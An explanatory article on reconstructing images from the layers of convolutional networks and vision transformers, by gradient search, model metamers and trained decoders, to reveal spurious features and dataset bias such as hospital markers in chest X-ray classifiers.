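# Reconstructing a Neural Network's Internal Representations to Find Biases in Its Training Data

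## Layers, representations and biased training data

A neural network that classifies images is made of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer's numbers give the answer, such as "cat" or "pneumonia". Inversion rebuilds an image from the numbers in one layer. Researchers use it mainly to find out what the network keeps of an image and what it discards before reaching an answer. Occasionally the rebuilt image also reveals a fault, in which the network has kept something its task did not require, probably because of a peculiarity in its training images.

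### How a classifier learns

A classifier's behaviour depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random or come from a network trained earlier on other images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used a network with 6,963,081 parameters in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. During training, a program feeds the network labelled images in small batches. For each batch, it computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the labels, and then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

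This procedure does not specify which aspects of an image matter. *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), gives the example of a fork. A fork needs a handle and two to four tines, but its colour, size and orientation are irrelevant. Developers hope that the network will learn this from enough pictures of forks. But learning something else that the pictured forks have in common, such as a plate next to them, reduces the loss just as well.

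Developers keep some images out of training to check the result. Zech and colleagues divided their patients into three groups: 70% for setting the parameters, 10% for decisions such as when to stop training, and 20% for the final test.

### Layers, units and representations

The older of the two main designs for image networks, the convolutional network, slides small filters over the image. A filter is a grid of parameters. At every position the network multiplies the numbers under the grid by the filter's own numbers and adds up the products, so the result is high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. The results together form a feature map. Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020), in *InsideBias*, give the formula for the i-th feature map of a layer, which in slightly simplified notation is

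Aᵢ = g(Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ∗ Bⱼ + bᵢ)

Here the Bⱼ are the feature maps of the previous layer, fᵢⱼ is the filter that links map j to map i, ∗ is the sliding multiplication, bᵢ is a constant, and g is a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A unit is a single element of a layer and outputs one number.

A layer's representation of an image is all of the layer's outputs for that image, written as one long list. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) describes the network as two parts, split at the chosen layer. The lower part Φ turns the image x into the representation z = Φ(x), and the upper part Ψ turns z into the output, so the whole network is f(x) = Ψ(Φ(x)). Because Ψ receives only z, the output may depend on any information still in z but not on information that Φ has discarded. The depth of z is the number of layers between it and the image.

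Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed images from each layer of a version of AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012. The network takes an image of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, about 155,000 numbers, and outputs 1,000 numbers. A unit in the first layer depends on a patch of the image 11 pixels wide. By the fifth convolution the patch is 163 pixels wide, and after that every unit depends on the whole image. Reconstructions from the first few layers matched the original almost exactly. Those from the later convolutional layers were faithful but increasingly fuzzy. The deepest layers produced a loose arrangement of parts, with a flamingo appearing several times at different places and sizes.

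The patterns that units respond to also change with depth. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe early units that respond to edges and corners, middle units that respond to components such as a door or a leaf, and late units that respond to entire buildings or trees.

### Vision transformers

Many newer image networks use a different design, the vision transformer. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, explain that it cuts the image into equal square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch. Most models add an extra token, which belongs to no patch, to gather information about the whole image. All the tokens then pass through a series of blocks, where an operation called self-attention mixes information between them. The final classification usually depends on the extra token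 alone.

Vision transformers also progress from simple to complex patterns. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports hand annotations of about 6,600 features across all layers of three transformers. Colours and lines were common in the early layers, and objects in the late ones. One early feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies neatly within the patch grid. A deeper one responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

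Early and late layers differ less in vision transformers than in convolutional networks, though. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that even the lowest transformer layers combine information from nearby patches with information from across the image, and that low and high layers resemble each other far more than they do in ResNet, a widely used convolutional network. The lower half of ResNet's layers corresponded roughly to the lowest quarter of the transformer's, so layers at the same relative depth in the two designs are not equivalent.

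An investigator who wants to invert a transformer also has to choose which tokens to invert. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports a test of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a frozen network's representation as input. In the middle layers, the image-level token held less information about the object's category than the average patch token did, and it overtook the patch tokens only in the final layers. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) concludes that the image-level token plays a minor part until the last layer, which spreads the same information over all tokens. A single patch token from that layer was enough, on average, to classify 75.75% of the validation images correctly. Raghu and colleagues, however, found that patch tokens in the final block still resembled their own part of the image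 most closely. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a token can carry information about the whole image and still resemble its own patch most, but they make it risky to treat a patch token from a late layer as a record of its patch. A background object may well be recoverable from the patch tokens at a depth where the image-level token holds no trace of it.

### Dataset bias and spurious features

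Dataset bias is a regularity in the training data that does not hold where people will use the network, or that the network should not rely on there. A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as typical examples. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, distinguish spurious features from the features that define the class. For example, a handwritten digit is a 4 because of its shape, whatever its colour.

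The X-ray classifier of Zech and colleagues is a clear example. When radiology technicians take an X-ray, they place a small metal token at the edge of the field of view, and its appearance often varies between hospitals. The researchers pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, with images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. In the pooled collection, the token is a useful predictor of the label because it helps identify the hospital, even though it is unrelated to the condition of the patient's lungs.

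A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from either place. It did not need the metal token, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with near certainty. The features that reveal a hospital can therefore be spread across an image and be much harder to point out than a piece of metal.

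The words "or should not count" in the definition cover a different case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain predicts a collapsed lung in other hospitals too. A network that detects drains may stay accurate in those hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who arrives at the emergency department without a drain.

### Why a good test score hides the fault

Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it; chance gives 0.5. Their classifier reached 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals it had learned from, and 0.815 on images from a third source in Indiana. Ranking the held-out images by hospital alone gives 0.861. These images came from the same two hospitals as the training images, with the same imbalance in pneumonia rates, so identifying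 the hospital helped predict pneumonia in both sets.

They then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. With a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana, so a developer who saw only the held-out scores would have chosen the worse classifier. The Indiana figures are rough because that set contains only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be noise.

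Testing a classifier on another hospital's images can reveal a bias, as long as those images don't share it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied classifiers that lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. Some of the remaining performance came from patients' positions rather than signs of disease, because patients with and without COVID-19 were positioned systematically differently in both the training images and the new ones.

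Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, argued that high accuracy proves little about networks that recognise attributes of faces and scenes, because the test images may have a similar bias to the training images. One of their networks estimated forty attributes of celebrity faces, including whether the person wore lipstick. Covering the mouth, or pasting in a different one, hardly changed the lipstick score. To find many such cases, they compared the patterns inside the network that each pair of attributes depended on. Smiling and black hair, for instance, should have little in common, so if both depend on the same features around the eyes, the network has learned a bias. By this measure, "wearing lipstick" and "double chin" were among the four most biased attributes, although their error rates of 8.1% and 4.5% were better than the average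 of 11.1%.

The training data alone are not enough to tell what a network has learned from them. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with counting labels, which doesn't require examining the network. For the five combinations of attributes that label counts marked as most dangerous, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 60.4%. For the five that their own method picked out, it fell from 73.8% to 40.2%. They also biased training sets on purpose and found that a small imbalance badly affected some pairs of attributes but barely affected others.

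Their method requires someone to first list which attributes ought to be related (597 pairs in the case of faces). It cannot detect a feature that nobody has listed as an attribute.

### Rebuilding the input from several depths

Reconstruction does not require a list of suspected biases. An investigator computes an image's representation at several layers, rebuilds images from each, and looks for details that remain even though the task does not need them. Rombach and colleagues rebuild many images from one representation. The representation contains the features that stay constant across these images, and the network has discarded those that vary. In a face recognition network, glasses stayed visible at every layer they examined. Mordvintsev and colleagues had earlier found arms attached to dumbbells, using a related technique that starts from a class instead of an image.

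A tag in a reconstruction from the first layers means little, since those layers keep nearly everything. It is more suspicious if it survives in a deep layer, after the network has discarded much of the rest. There is some evidence that the depth to watch depends on the kind of feature. For *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) planted artificial shortcuts in medical images. According to a summary in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), noise spread over the whole image affected the early layers, and a small square affected the later ones.

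Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts. They attached 17 linear probes to the image half of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, and followed the probes' confidence from layer to layer. The final probes scored well, with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.91. Confidence on the images that might involve drains rose late, at the 13th of 16 blocks, while on one of the two tasks that compared scanners it jumped as early as the third. These results are at most a hint, because the late rise separated patients with and without a collapsed lung more clearly than images with and without a drain. In addition, one scanner group contained only four positive cases, and three of the five images the researchers inspected were labelled "no drain" but showed a drain.

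### From a picture to a bias

If an image rebuilt from a deep layer still shows the hospital's metal token, four things must be true before this counts as finding a bias in the training data.

1. **The picture shows what the representation holds.** Every reconstruction method brings its own assumptions about what images look like. A method that has processed thousands of X-rays with tokens in the corner may add one that the representation does not contain.

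2. **The network uses it.** Information can be recoverable from z while the upper part of the network gives it no weight. The test is to change it inside the network and see whether the output changes.

3. **The network learned it from the data.** A network may owe a dependence to its design, or to earlier training on a different collection, in which case the developer who goes looking for the fault in the X-rays will not find it there.

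4. **Someone would notice it unprompted.** It is easy to spot a token in the corner after reading about tokens. Zech and colleagues had a network that told Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its inpatient images without a single error. The emergency images were stored with black and white reversed, and the researchers became aware of this only when they went through the images by hand.

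## Inputs a network cannot tell apart

A pre-image of a representation z is any input x for which Φ(x) = z. There are usually many. For example, AlexNet's output contains far fewer numbers than its input, so a vast number of different images produce the same or nearly the same output. If a property of the image can change without affecting z, the layer is invariant to that property.

Later layers receive only z, so two images that share a representation at one layer also share one at every later layer. A photograph's pre-images therefore become more varied with depth or stay equally varied. Inversion finds one of these pre-images, and what an investigator can conclude from it depends on how the search selected it over the others.

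### An image made of three numbers

Suppose that an image consists of only three numbers: the shape of the object s, the background g and the lighting r. A deep layer keeps a single number:

z = 0.7s + 0.3g

An image with s = 1 and g = 1 gives z = 1. So do all of these:

| Shape s | Background g | Lighting r | 0.7s + 0.3g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.3 | anything | 0.91 + 0.09 = 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | anything | 0.49 + 0.51 = 1 |
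| 0.4 | 2.4 | anything | 0.28 + 0.72 = 1 |
| 0 | 3.33 | anything | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Lighting is an invariance, since r can take any value without changing z. Background is not, because changing g alone changes z, but a change in background can offset a change in shape. Raising g by 1 adds 0.3 to z and lowering s by 3/7 subtracts 0.3, so background has 3/7 the weight of shape. This is a fault if the task is to recognise the object, and in the last row the background makes up for having no object in the image.

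z contains only the weighted sum of s and g, so z alone does not determine either one. A reconstruction still has to show a specific shape against a specific background, so how the sum is divided between them depends on the search.

One search method starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly changes them slightly in the direction that brings 0.7s + 0.3g closer to 1. Each step changes s and g in the ratio 7 to 3 and leaves r unchanged. A search that starts at s = 0, g = 0, r = 0.5 ends at about s = 1.21, g = 0.52, r = 0.5. A search that starts at s = 0.2, g = 0.9, r = −0.4 ends at about s = 0.91, g = 1.21, r = −0.4. Both results are valid pre-images, though neither is the original image. Their lighting differs because the search never changed it. An investigator who compares many such results can see that the layer does not respond to lighting.

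Adding a very small penalty on large values, s² + g² + r², makes every search end near s = 1.21, g = 0.52, r = 0, whatever its starting point. The reconstructions then all have nearly the same lighting, even though z contains no information about it.

### Searching for a pre-image of a photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi do the same with real networks. Their search starts from random noise, so that the target representation is its only information about the original photograph x₀. It then looks for the image x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

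E(x) = ‖Φ(σx) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λ₁ Σ |xᵢⱼ|^α + λ₂ Σ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²]^(β/2)

The first term is the squared distance between the candidate's representation and the target, divided by the target's squared length to make values comparable across layers. A perfect match gives zero. The constant σ only rescales x to the network's normal input range.

The second term, the α-norm penalty, keeps pixels from taking extreme values. Here x is the difference from the average image, and α is 6. Doubling a pixel's value in x multiplies its penalty by 64, so the penalty is very small for ordinary pixels but large for extreme ones.

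The third term is the total variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patches over speckle. With β = 1, isolated spikes appeared in the reconstructions. Mahendran and Vedaldi used β = 2, which removes the spikes but blurs edges. Along a single row of pixels, one jump of 10 then adds 100 to the penalty, while ten steps of 1 add only 10, so the search tends to produce a gradual slope instead of a sharp edge.

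The two penalties are the method's prior, its assumptions about images in general. Without them, the search could produce images that no camera could, and a network trained on photographs responds to such images more or less arbitrarily. The prior is crude: it favours moderate values and smoothness but contains no information about birds, faces or hospitals, so it could not add a metal token to the corner of an X-ray. A decoder trained on many images contains far more information about them, which helped Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, to recover colours and rough contours even from a network's class probabilities.

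To minimise E, the program uses gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a network, but it holds the parameters fixed and changes the pixels instead. The program computes the gradient ∇E, which gives the effect of each pixel on E, and then takes a step:

μ ← 0.9μ − η∇E(x)

x ← x + μ

The number η sets the size of the step. The vector μ, called the momentum, is a running average of recent gradients, so movements that persist from step to step build up and those that keep reversing cancel out. After a few hundred steps, the program makes η ten times smaller and continues until E stops improving. This method requires access to the network's parameters because the gradient has to pass back through every layer up to the one being studied.

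### Inverting every layer of AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet's representations of 100 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network has 20 layers if every operation is counted as one. They measured the error of each reconstruction as the distance between its representation and the target, divided by the average distance between the representations of two of the photographs. An error of 20% therefore means that the reconstruction's representation is a fifth as far from its target as one photograph's typically is from another's.

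The table shows the average error at four of the layers for three strengths of the total variation penalty, with the chosen strength in bold.

| Layer | Weak penalty | Ten times stronger | A hundred times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | **10.0%** | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Third convolution | 14.5% | **14.4%** | 25.6% |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6% | 15.4% | **25.7%** |
| Last layer | 5.3% | 5.9% | **8.5%** |

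At the chosen strengths, the error exceeded 20% in only four of the 20 layers, with a maximum of 25.7%. The researchers measured a higher error, 28%, for HOG, an older, hand-designed way of describing images by the directions of their edges. This surprised them, because they had expected a deep network to be much harder to invert than HOG.

The strength of the penalty matters more than these figures suggest. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose it partly by eye, because they wanted pictures that a person could interpret. At the fifth convolution, this meant accepting twice the error that the weakest penalty gave. When they used a much weaker penalty for the deep layers, the error was lower and the representations matched very well, but the images hardly resembled photographs.

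The error measures only how closely two representations agree, without comparing the reconstruction with the original photograph. That was deliberate, because an image that looks different but has the same representation reveals an invariance. But a low error is no evidence that the picture looks like the original, that a person could recognise it, or that other pre-images would look similar.

### Several pictures from one representation

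Mahendran and Vedaldi produced five clearly different reconstructions of a photograph from a single representation of it, the 1,000 scores that the network then converts into probabilities. All five were practically equivalent to the photograph in that representation.

Differences of this kind could also arise because some searches got stuck before reaching a good match. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, checked this by inverting each of 24 photographs from 24 different random starts. The errors hardly varied between starts, except under the strongest penalty, which they preferred for the deepest layers. For those layers they relied instead on whether the network gave the reconstruction the same class label as the original. With a suitable penalty, in most cases it did so for more than 80% of reconstructions, including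 some that looked very odd.

They then compared several reconstructions from each of three layers of VGG-VD-16, a later and much deeper convolutional network. The legs of a spoonbill, a wading bird, were in slightly different positions in each reconstruction from the fifth group of convolutions. Reconstructions from closer to the output showed copies of the bird or its parts at different places and sizes, much like the flamingos from AlexNet. An abstract painting kept its general texture, but the corners, edges and colours of its patches moved from one reconstruction to the next. A monkey's eye came out about 20% larger than in the photograph. The layer had evidently kept what things were but discarded their exact position and size.

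This happens at different stages in different networks. VGG-VD-16 has three times as many intermediate layers as AlexNet, and reconstructions from its last convolutions were about as abstract as those from AlexNet's last convolution, though with finer detail in a fox's nose and eyes. Even AlexNet's final layer, whose 1,000 numbers are meant only as class scores, preserved some details of the particular photograph. An investigator may therefore find traces of a background or a pair of glasses in a late layer.

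A reconstruction can also match only part of a representation. When Mahendran and Vedaldi matched only the central five by five positions of a layer's feature maps, the rebuilt region was sometimes much smaller than the area that could in theory affect those units. They also tested a network whose early filters form two separate groups. Matching one group recovered mostly colour, while matching the other recovered mostly sharp edges and brightness. Partial matching could help locate a suspicious detail inside a layer, for example by showing that it comes from the colour filters alone.

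Some reconstructions from the deepest layers of VGG-VD-16 contained large areas of green. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the green probably came from the network, because the penalties treat all colours alike. The colour may reflect the grass and leaves in ImageNet photographs, but confirming this would require examining both those photographs and networks trained on different ones.

In a small study, 13 people were shown pairs of reconstructions made with different penalties and chose the one that was easier to understand. They always preferred some penalty to none, and they preferred a strong one for very deep layers. This supports using penalties to make pictures legible, but it also means that a picture from a deep layer is legible partly because of the penalties.

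### Showing the pre-images to people

Perception researchers have studied the images produced without penalties. They call them metamers, a term from colour vision for lights that look identical despite having different mixtures of wavelengths. The existence of such lights showed that people do not sense wavelength directly (*MAME*, 2025). *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is an image or sound, made from noise, that produces the same response at a chosen layer as a natural image or sound. It is a pre-image of that response, or as close to one as the search can get.

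In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognise metamers from successive depths. They used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck, and ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent for every metamer. They optimised only for matching representations, without rewarding smoothness or natural-looking colours.

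A metamer was used in the experiment only if it passed two checks. First, its representation had to match the target better than chance on three measures, with chance estimated from a million random pairs of training images. Second, the network had to assign it to the same one of the 16 categories as the original photograph. These checks were stricter than Mahendran and Vedaldi's and make it unlikely that a strange-looking metamer resulted from a failed search.

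Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose among 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people chose correctly for 89% of natural images, and the online participants did at least as well.

The researchers first tested five standard networks trained on ImageNet. Metamers from the early layers looked like the original photographs, and people generally recognised them. Recognition fell with depth, to near chance at the latest layers. Many of these late metamers looked like pure noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Five further networks trained on larger collections gave the same result, as did two speech networks, whose late metamers sounded like noise.

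Asking whether people can recognise a metamer is a more lenient test than asking whether it looks the same as the original image. People can notice differences that don't affect what an object is, and a network trained only to name objects need not preserve them. But if a network discarded only the information people ignore when they name an object, people should still be able to recognise its metamers. Passing the test would prove little, because a layer that copied its input would also pass.

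### The effect of training

Feather and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks trained in several other ways, and most of the changes made little difference.

Self-supervised networks learn without labels, typically by giving similar representations to different crops of the same photograph. Their metamers also became unrecognisable in the late layers, although some did better in the middle layers. Training on photographs repainted in other styles, which makes a network rely more on shape and less on texture, had no measurable effect on how recognisable the metamers were.

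Metamers from all the adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise than those from standard ones. In adversarial training, a program works out a tiny change to each training image that would push the network towards a wrong answer, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Training with random changes of the same size gave no such benefit. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and the scores somewhat overstate how recognisable they were, since with only 16 options a person can sometimes guess correctly from a badly distorted image.

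It is not clear why adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable. The training is meant to make networks resistant to small hostile changes, but among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Another modification, which reduced the distortion that arises when a network shrinks its feature maps, made metamers from the middle layers more recognisable but hardly helped those from the end of the network.

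Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally failed to recognise those generated from the late layers of standard networks. Across many networks and layers, the metamers that were hard for people to recognise were also hard for other networks. Many of a standard network's invariances therefore seem to be peculiar to that network. Most of these networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the training data alone cannot explain the invariances in which they differ.

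These searches use gradient descent, which does not sample evenly from the full set of metamers and may reach some kinds more easily than others. Feather and colleagues argue that this uneven sampling cannot account for the gap between people and networks, but it could exaggerate or hide differences between networks.

### How much the penalties contribute

Mahendran and Vedaldi's deep reconstructions contained recognisable parts of animals, while the metamers looked like noise. To test whether the penalties explain this difference, Feather and colleagues added them to their own search on a standard AlexNet. People recognised more of the resulting images, though fewer than those from an adversarially trained network and far fewer than natural photographs. The images' representations also tended to match those of the originals less well. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400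 metamers from AlexNet's first tested layer passed the checks.

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* that the choice of penalty is the main reason earlier researchers disagreed about whether deep layers ignore the same things as people. They inverted the same networks in three ways: without a penalty, with penalties that favour natural-looking images, and with a penalty that pushes the reconstruction to look as different as possible from the original. They then used an automatic measure of visual similarity to determine whether each result was closer to the original photograph or to the noise from which the search started. The table gives the percentage of results that were closer to the photograph. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small images.

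| Network | No penalty | Natural-looking | As different as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard, ImageNet | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ResNet50, adversarial training, ImageNet | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| VGG16, standard, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| VGG16, adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 41% | 1% |

The adversarially trained VGG16 is the clearest example. Its representation preserves much of what people see according to the middle column, but almost nothing according to the first. Both columns test the same network and differ only in the search used.

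The automatic measure only approximates human judgement, so Nanda and colleagues also asked people to make the same choice for the reconstructions made without a penalty. People matched the reconstruction to the photograph 5% of the time for the standard ResNet50 and 99.5% of the time for the adversarially trained one, compared with 51% for the automatic measure on the latter. The measure ranked the networks in roughly the same order as people did, but its absolute values are unreliable.

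Penalties can also remove detail that the representation contains. When the original image was random noise, penalties that favor natural-looking images prevented its reconstruction, because they suppress fine detail wherever it occurs. This can hide dataset bias. If a network identifies a hospital by the grain in its scanner's images, the representation may contain that grain, but a smoothness penalty would remove it from the reconstruction. A clean reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores fine texture.

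### Later experiments

Much of what a network ignores is specific to that network, so Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried generating images that match several networks at once. Their program adjusts an image for ten steps to match one network, ten to match the next and so on, until it matches all of them. For groups of convolutional networks, this gave recognisable images even at 80% of the networks' depth, without any penalty for looking unnatural. Other networks, rather than people, were used to test recognition, and they identified late-layer metamers correctly about 42% of the time on average, against less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of adversarially trained vision transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise, while groups of standard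 transformers produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. The method may be less useful for finding a bias that only one of the networks has learned, because that bias is likely to be less visible in an image that must match them all.

*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) studies generated scenes that people judge to be the same as an original. It compares the representations of these scenes with those of the originals in the layers of an AlexNet trained to cope with blur. When attention had guided the generation, people were more likely to accept a scene as the same if its representation was closer to the original's, from the early layers to the late ones. The contrast with the noise-like metamers suggests that similar representations are a much better guide to similar appearance when both images look natural. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances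 in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs, which are sets of points and the links between them.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) object in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* that metamers explore only a narrow neighbourhood of the original image. They instead search for images that differ as much as possible from a reference, either in their pixels or at a chosen layer, while a single unit near the output keeps responding strongly. A generator trained on natural images supplies the candidates. In one test on an adversarially trained ResNet50, the resulting images were further from the reference in pixel distance than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other. The unit's response fell by 34% on average, so these images are not strictly pre-images.

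How the images differed depended on where the search pushed them to differ. In pixels, they differed mostly in brightness and contrast. At a middle layer they differed in texture and colour, and at a deep layer in viewpoint or the number of objects. In a recognition test with 25 people and 12 categories, images from the standard ResNet50 became easier to recognise when the search worked at a deeper layer. Images from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise, but they were still easier than the standard network's throughout. Metamers do not show these trends, so whether a network seems to become less like human vision with depth depends on which of its many equivalent images the researcher looks for.

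The three-number image shows why this could matter for finding a bias. Gradient descent from small random values ends near s = 1.21 and g = 0.52, with an obvious object and a faint background. It will almost never reach s = 0 and g = 3.33, where the background has replaced the object entirely. A search for the most different image that still gives z = 1 could find that case if its prior allows such an extreme background.

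## Decoders trained to rebuild the input

A search for a pre-image starts again from noise for every photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained a second network, a decoder, to turn representations directly back into images. Training takes 15 to 60 passes through ImageNet's training photographs, but the finished decoder takes only about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with about 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. The decoder learns only from pairs of representations and images, without a gradient from the network under study, so the method works even for older image descriptors that have no usable gradient.

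A decoder produces a best estimate of the original image, which can look very different from an image chosen to match the representation.

### Why the best guess is an average

For each training image xᵢ, the program computes the representation zᵢ = Φ(xᵢ) and passes it to the decoder f. It then adjusts the decoder's parameters, while leaving those of Φ alone, to reduce

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − f(zᵢ)‖²

This is the squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the reconstruction.

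Many images can share one representation, but the decoder can produce only one output for all of them. Suppose a pixel is white (1) in half of these images and black (0) in the other half. If the decoder outputs white, its squared error is 0 for half the images and 1 for the other half, so 0.5 on average. Black gives the same average. Mid-grey (0.5) gives an error of 0.25 for every image, so it minimizes the average error even though the pixel is not grey in any of the images.

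The same holds for whole images. Let m = E[x | z] be the mean of all natural images that could have produced z, each weighted by how common it is. For any answer c that the decoder might give,

E[‖x − c‖² | z] = E[‖x − m‖² | z] + ‖m − c‖²

The cross term is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on c, and the second is zero only if c = m. The best possible decoder therefore returns m, the average pre-image, and its remaining error is the first term.

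If z determines exactly where an edge lies, the edge is in the same place in all the images and stays sharp in their average. If the edge could lie anywhere within ten pixels, the average has a gradual slope ten pixels wide. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore treat the amount of blur as a measure of invariance. A hospital's metal token would look sharp if it appeared in the same place in every X-ray with that representation, and faint if it appeared in 30% of them.

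Real decoders only approximate the best one, and they also blur what they have not learned to reconstruct. Small objects are especially at risk because leaving them out adds little to the decoder's total error. A token 20 pixels wide, for example, covers less than 1% of a 227 by 227 image. Mahendran and Vedaldi also object that an average may be less informative than several separate pre-images about what a representation leaves undetermined. A smear in the corner could come from one token whose position varies or from several different tokens.

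### Reconstructions from each layer of AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, CONV1 to CONV5, followed by three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer. The FC8 decoder expands that layer's 1,000 class scores into a 4 by 4 grid of features, then doubles the grid's width and height five times to produce a 128 by 128 pixel image.

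Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the photographs, with a gradual loss of fine detail. The quality dropped visibly at FC6. Images from FC7 and FC8 were blurry but still had the right colours, with large objects in roughly the right places.

The researchers measured the distance between reconstruction and photograph on a scale where a random photograph would score about 100%. They described the error at FC6 as roughly twice that at CONV5. A later paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016), reports a smaller jump for the same method, from 35% at CONV5 to 51% at FC6, followed by 56% at FC7 and 58% at FC8. In both accounts, the error rises sharply where the network replaces a grid of 9,216 numbers, arranged by position, with a plain list of 4,096.

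The shorter list may not be the main cause. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders, networks that learn to encode an image and decode it again. These had the same design as AlexNet plus decoder, but training could also change the AlexNet half. Their reconstructions from CONV5 were almost perfect, and those from the fully connected layers were much less blurred than the ones from the original AlexNet. Since the representations were the same size, the difference must come from what AlexNet learned. It gives an estimate of how much information about the image a network loses by training for classification alone.

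The autoencoder results are also a reason to be cautious about using reconstruction error to measure information. Reconstructions were best from CONV4, while those from CONV1 had a fairly high error. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that the first layer loses detail because it moves its filters four pixels at a time, and that the deeper networks made up for some of that loss by learning more about what images usually look like.

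They also altered representations before decoding them. At FC6, giving all the active units the same value hardly changed the reconstruction, but switching off a random half of the units damaged it considerably. Nearly all the information about the image was in which units were active rather than how strongly. An investigator who looks only for a single unit that responds strongly to a suspected bias could therefore miss the bias.

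### The recoloured apple

To find out how the class scores preserve colour, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions. They computed the FC8 scores for all three images and passed them to the decoder, which recovered the colour accurately each time. The colour also affected AlexNet's classification.

They then repeated the reconstruction with only the five highest scores, setting the other 995 to zero, and again with only the other 995. Most of the information was in the 995 low scores, and the top five, which include the network's prediction, mattered little. For example, a green apple might score slightly higher for cucumber than a red one does, and a decoder trained on more than a million photographs can learn what many such small differences imply about colour.

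A background or a hospital token could leave similar traces in the scores without changing the predicted class. A classifier that outputs only the probability of pneumonia has no scores for rejected classes, so an investigator would have to look for these traces in an earlier layer.

### Do deep layers keep colour and position?

Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that all of AlexNet's layers preserve colours and the rough positions of objects. They noted that this somewhat contradicted Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions, which were sharper but completely lost both colours and positions in the deep layers.

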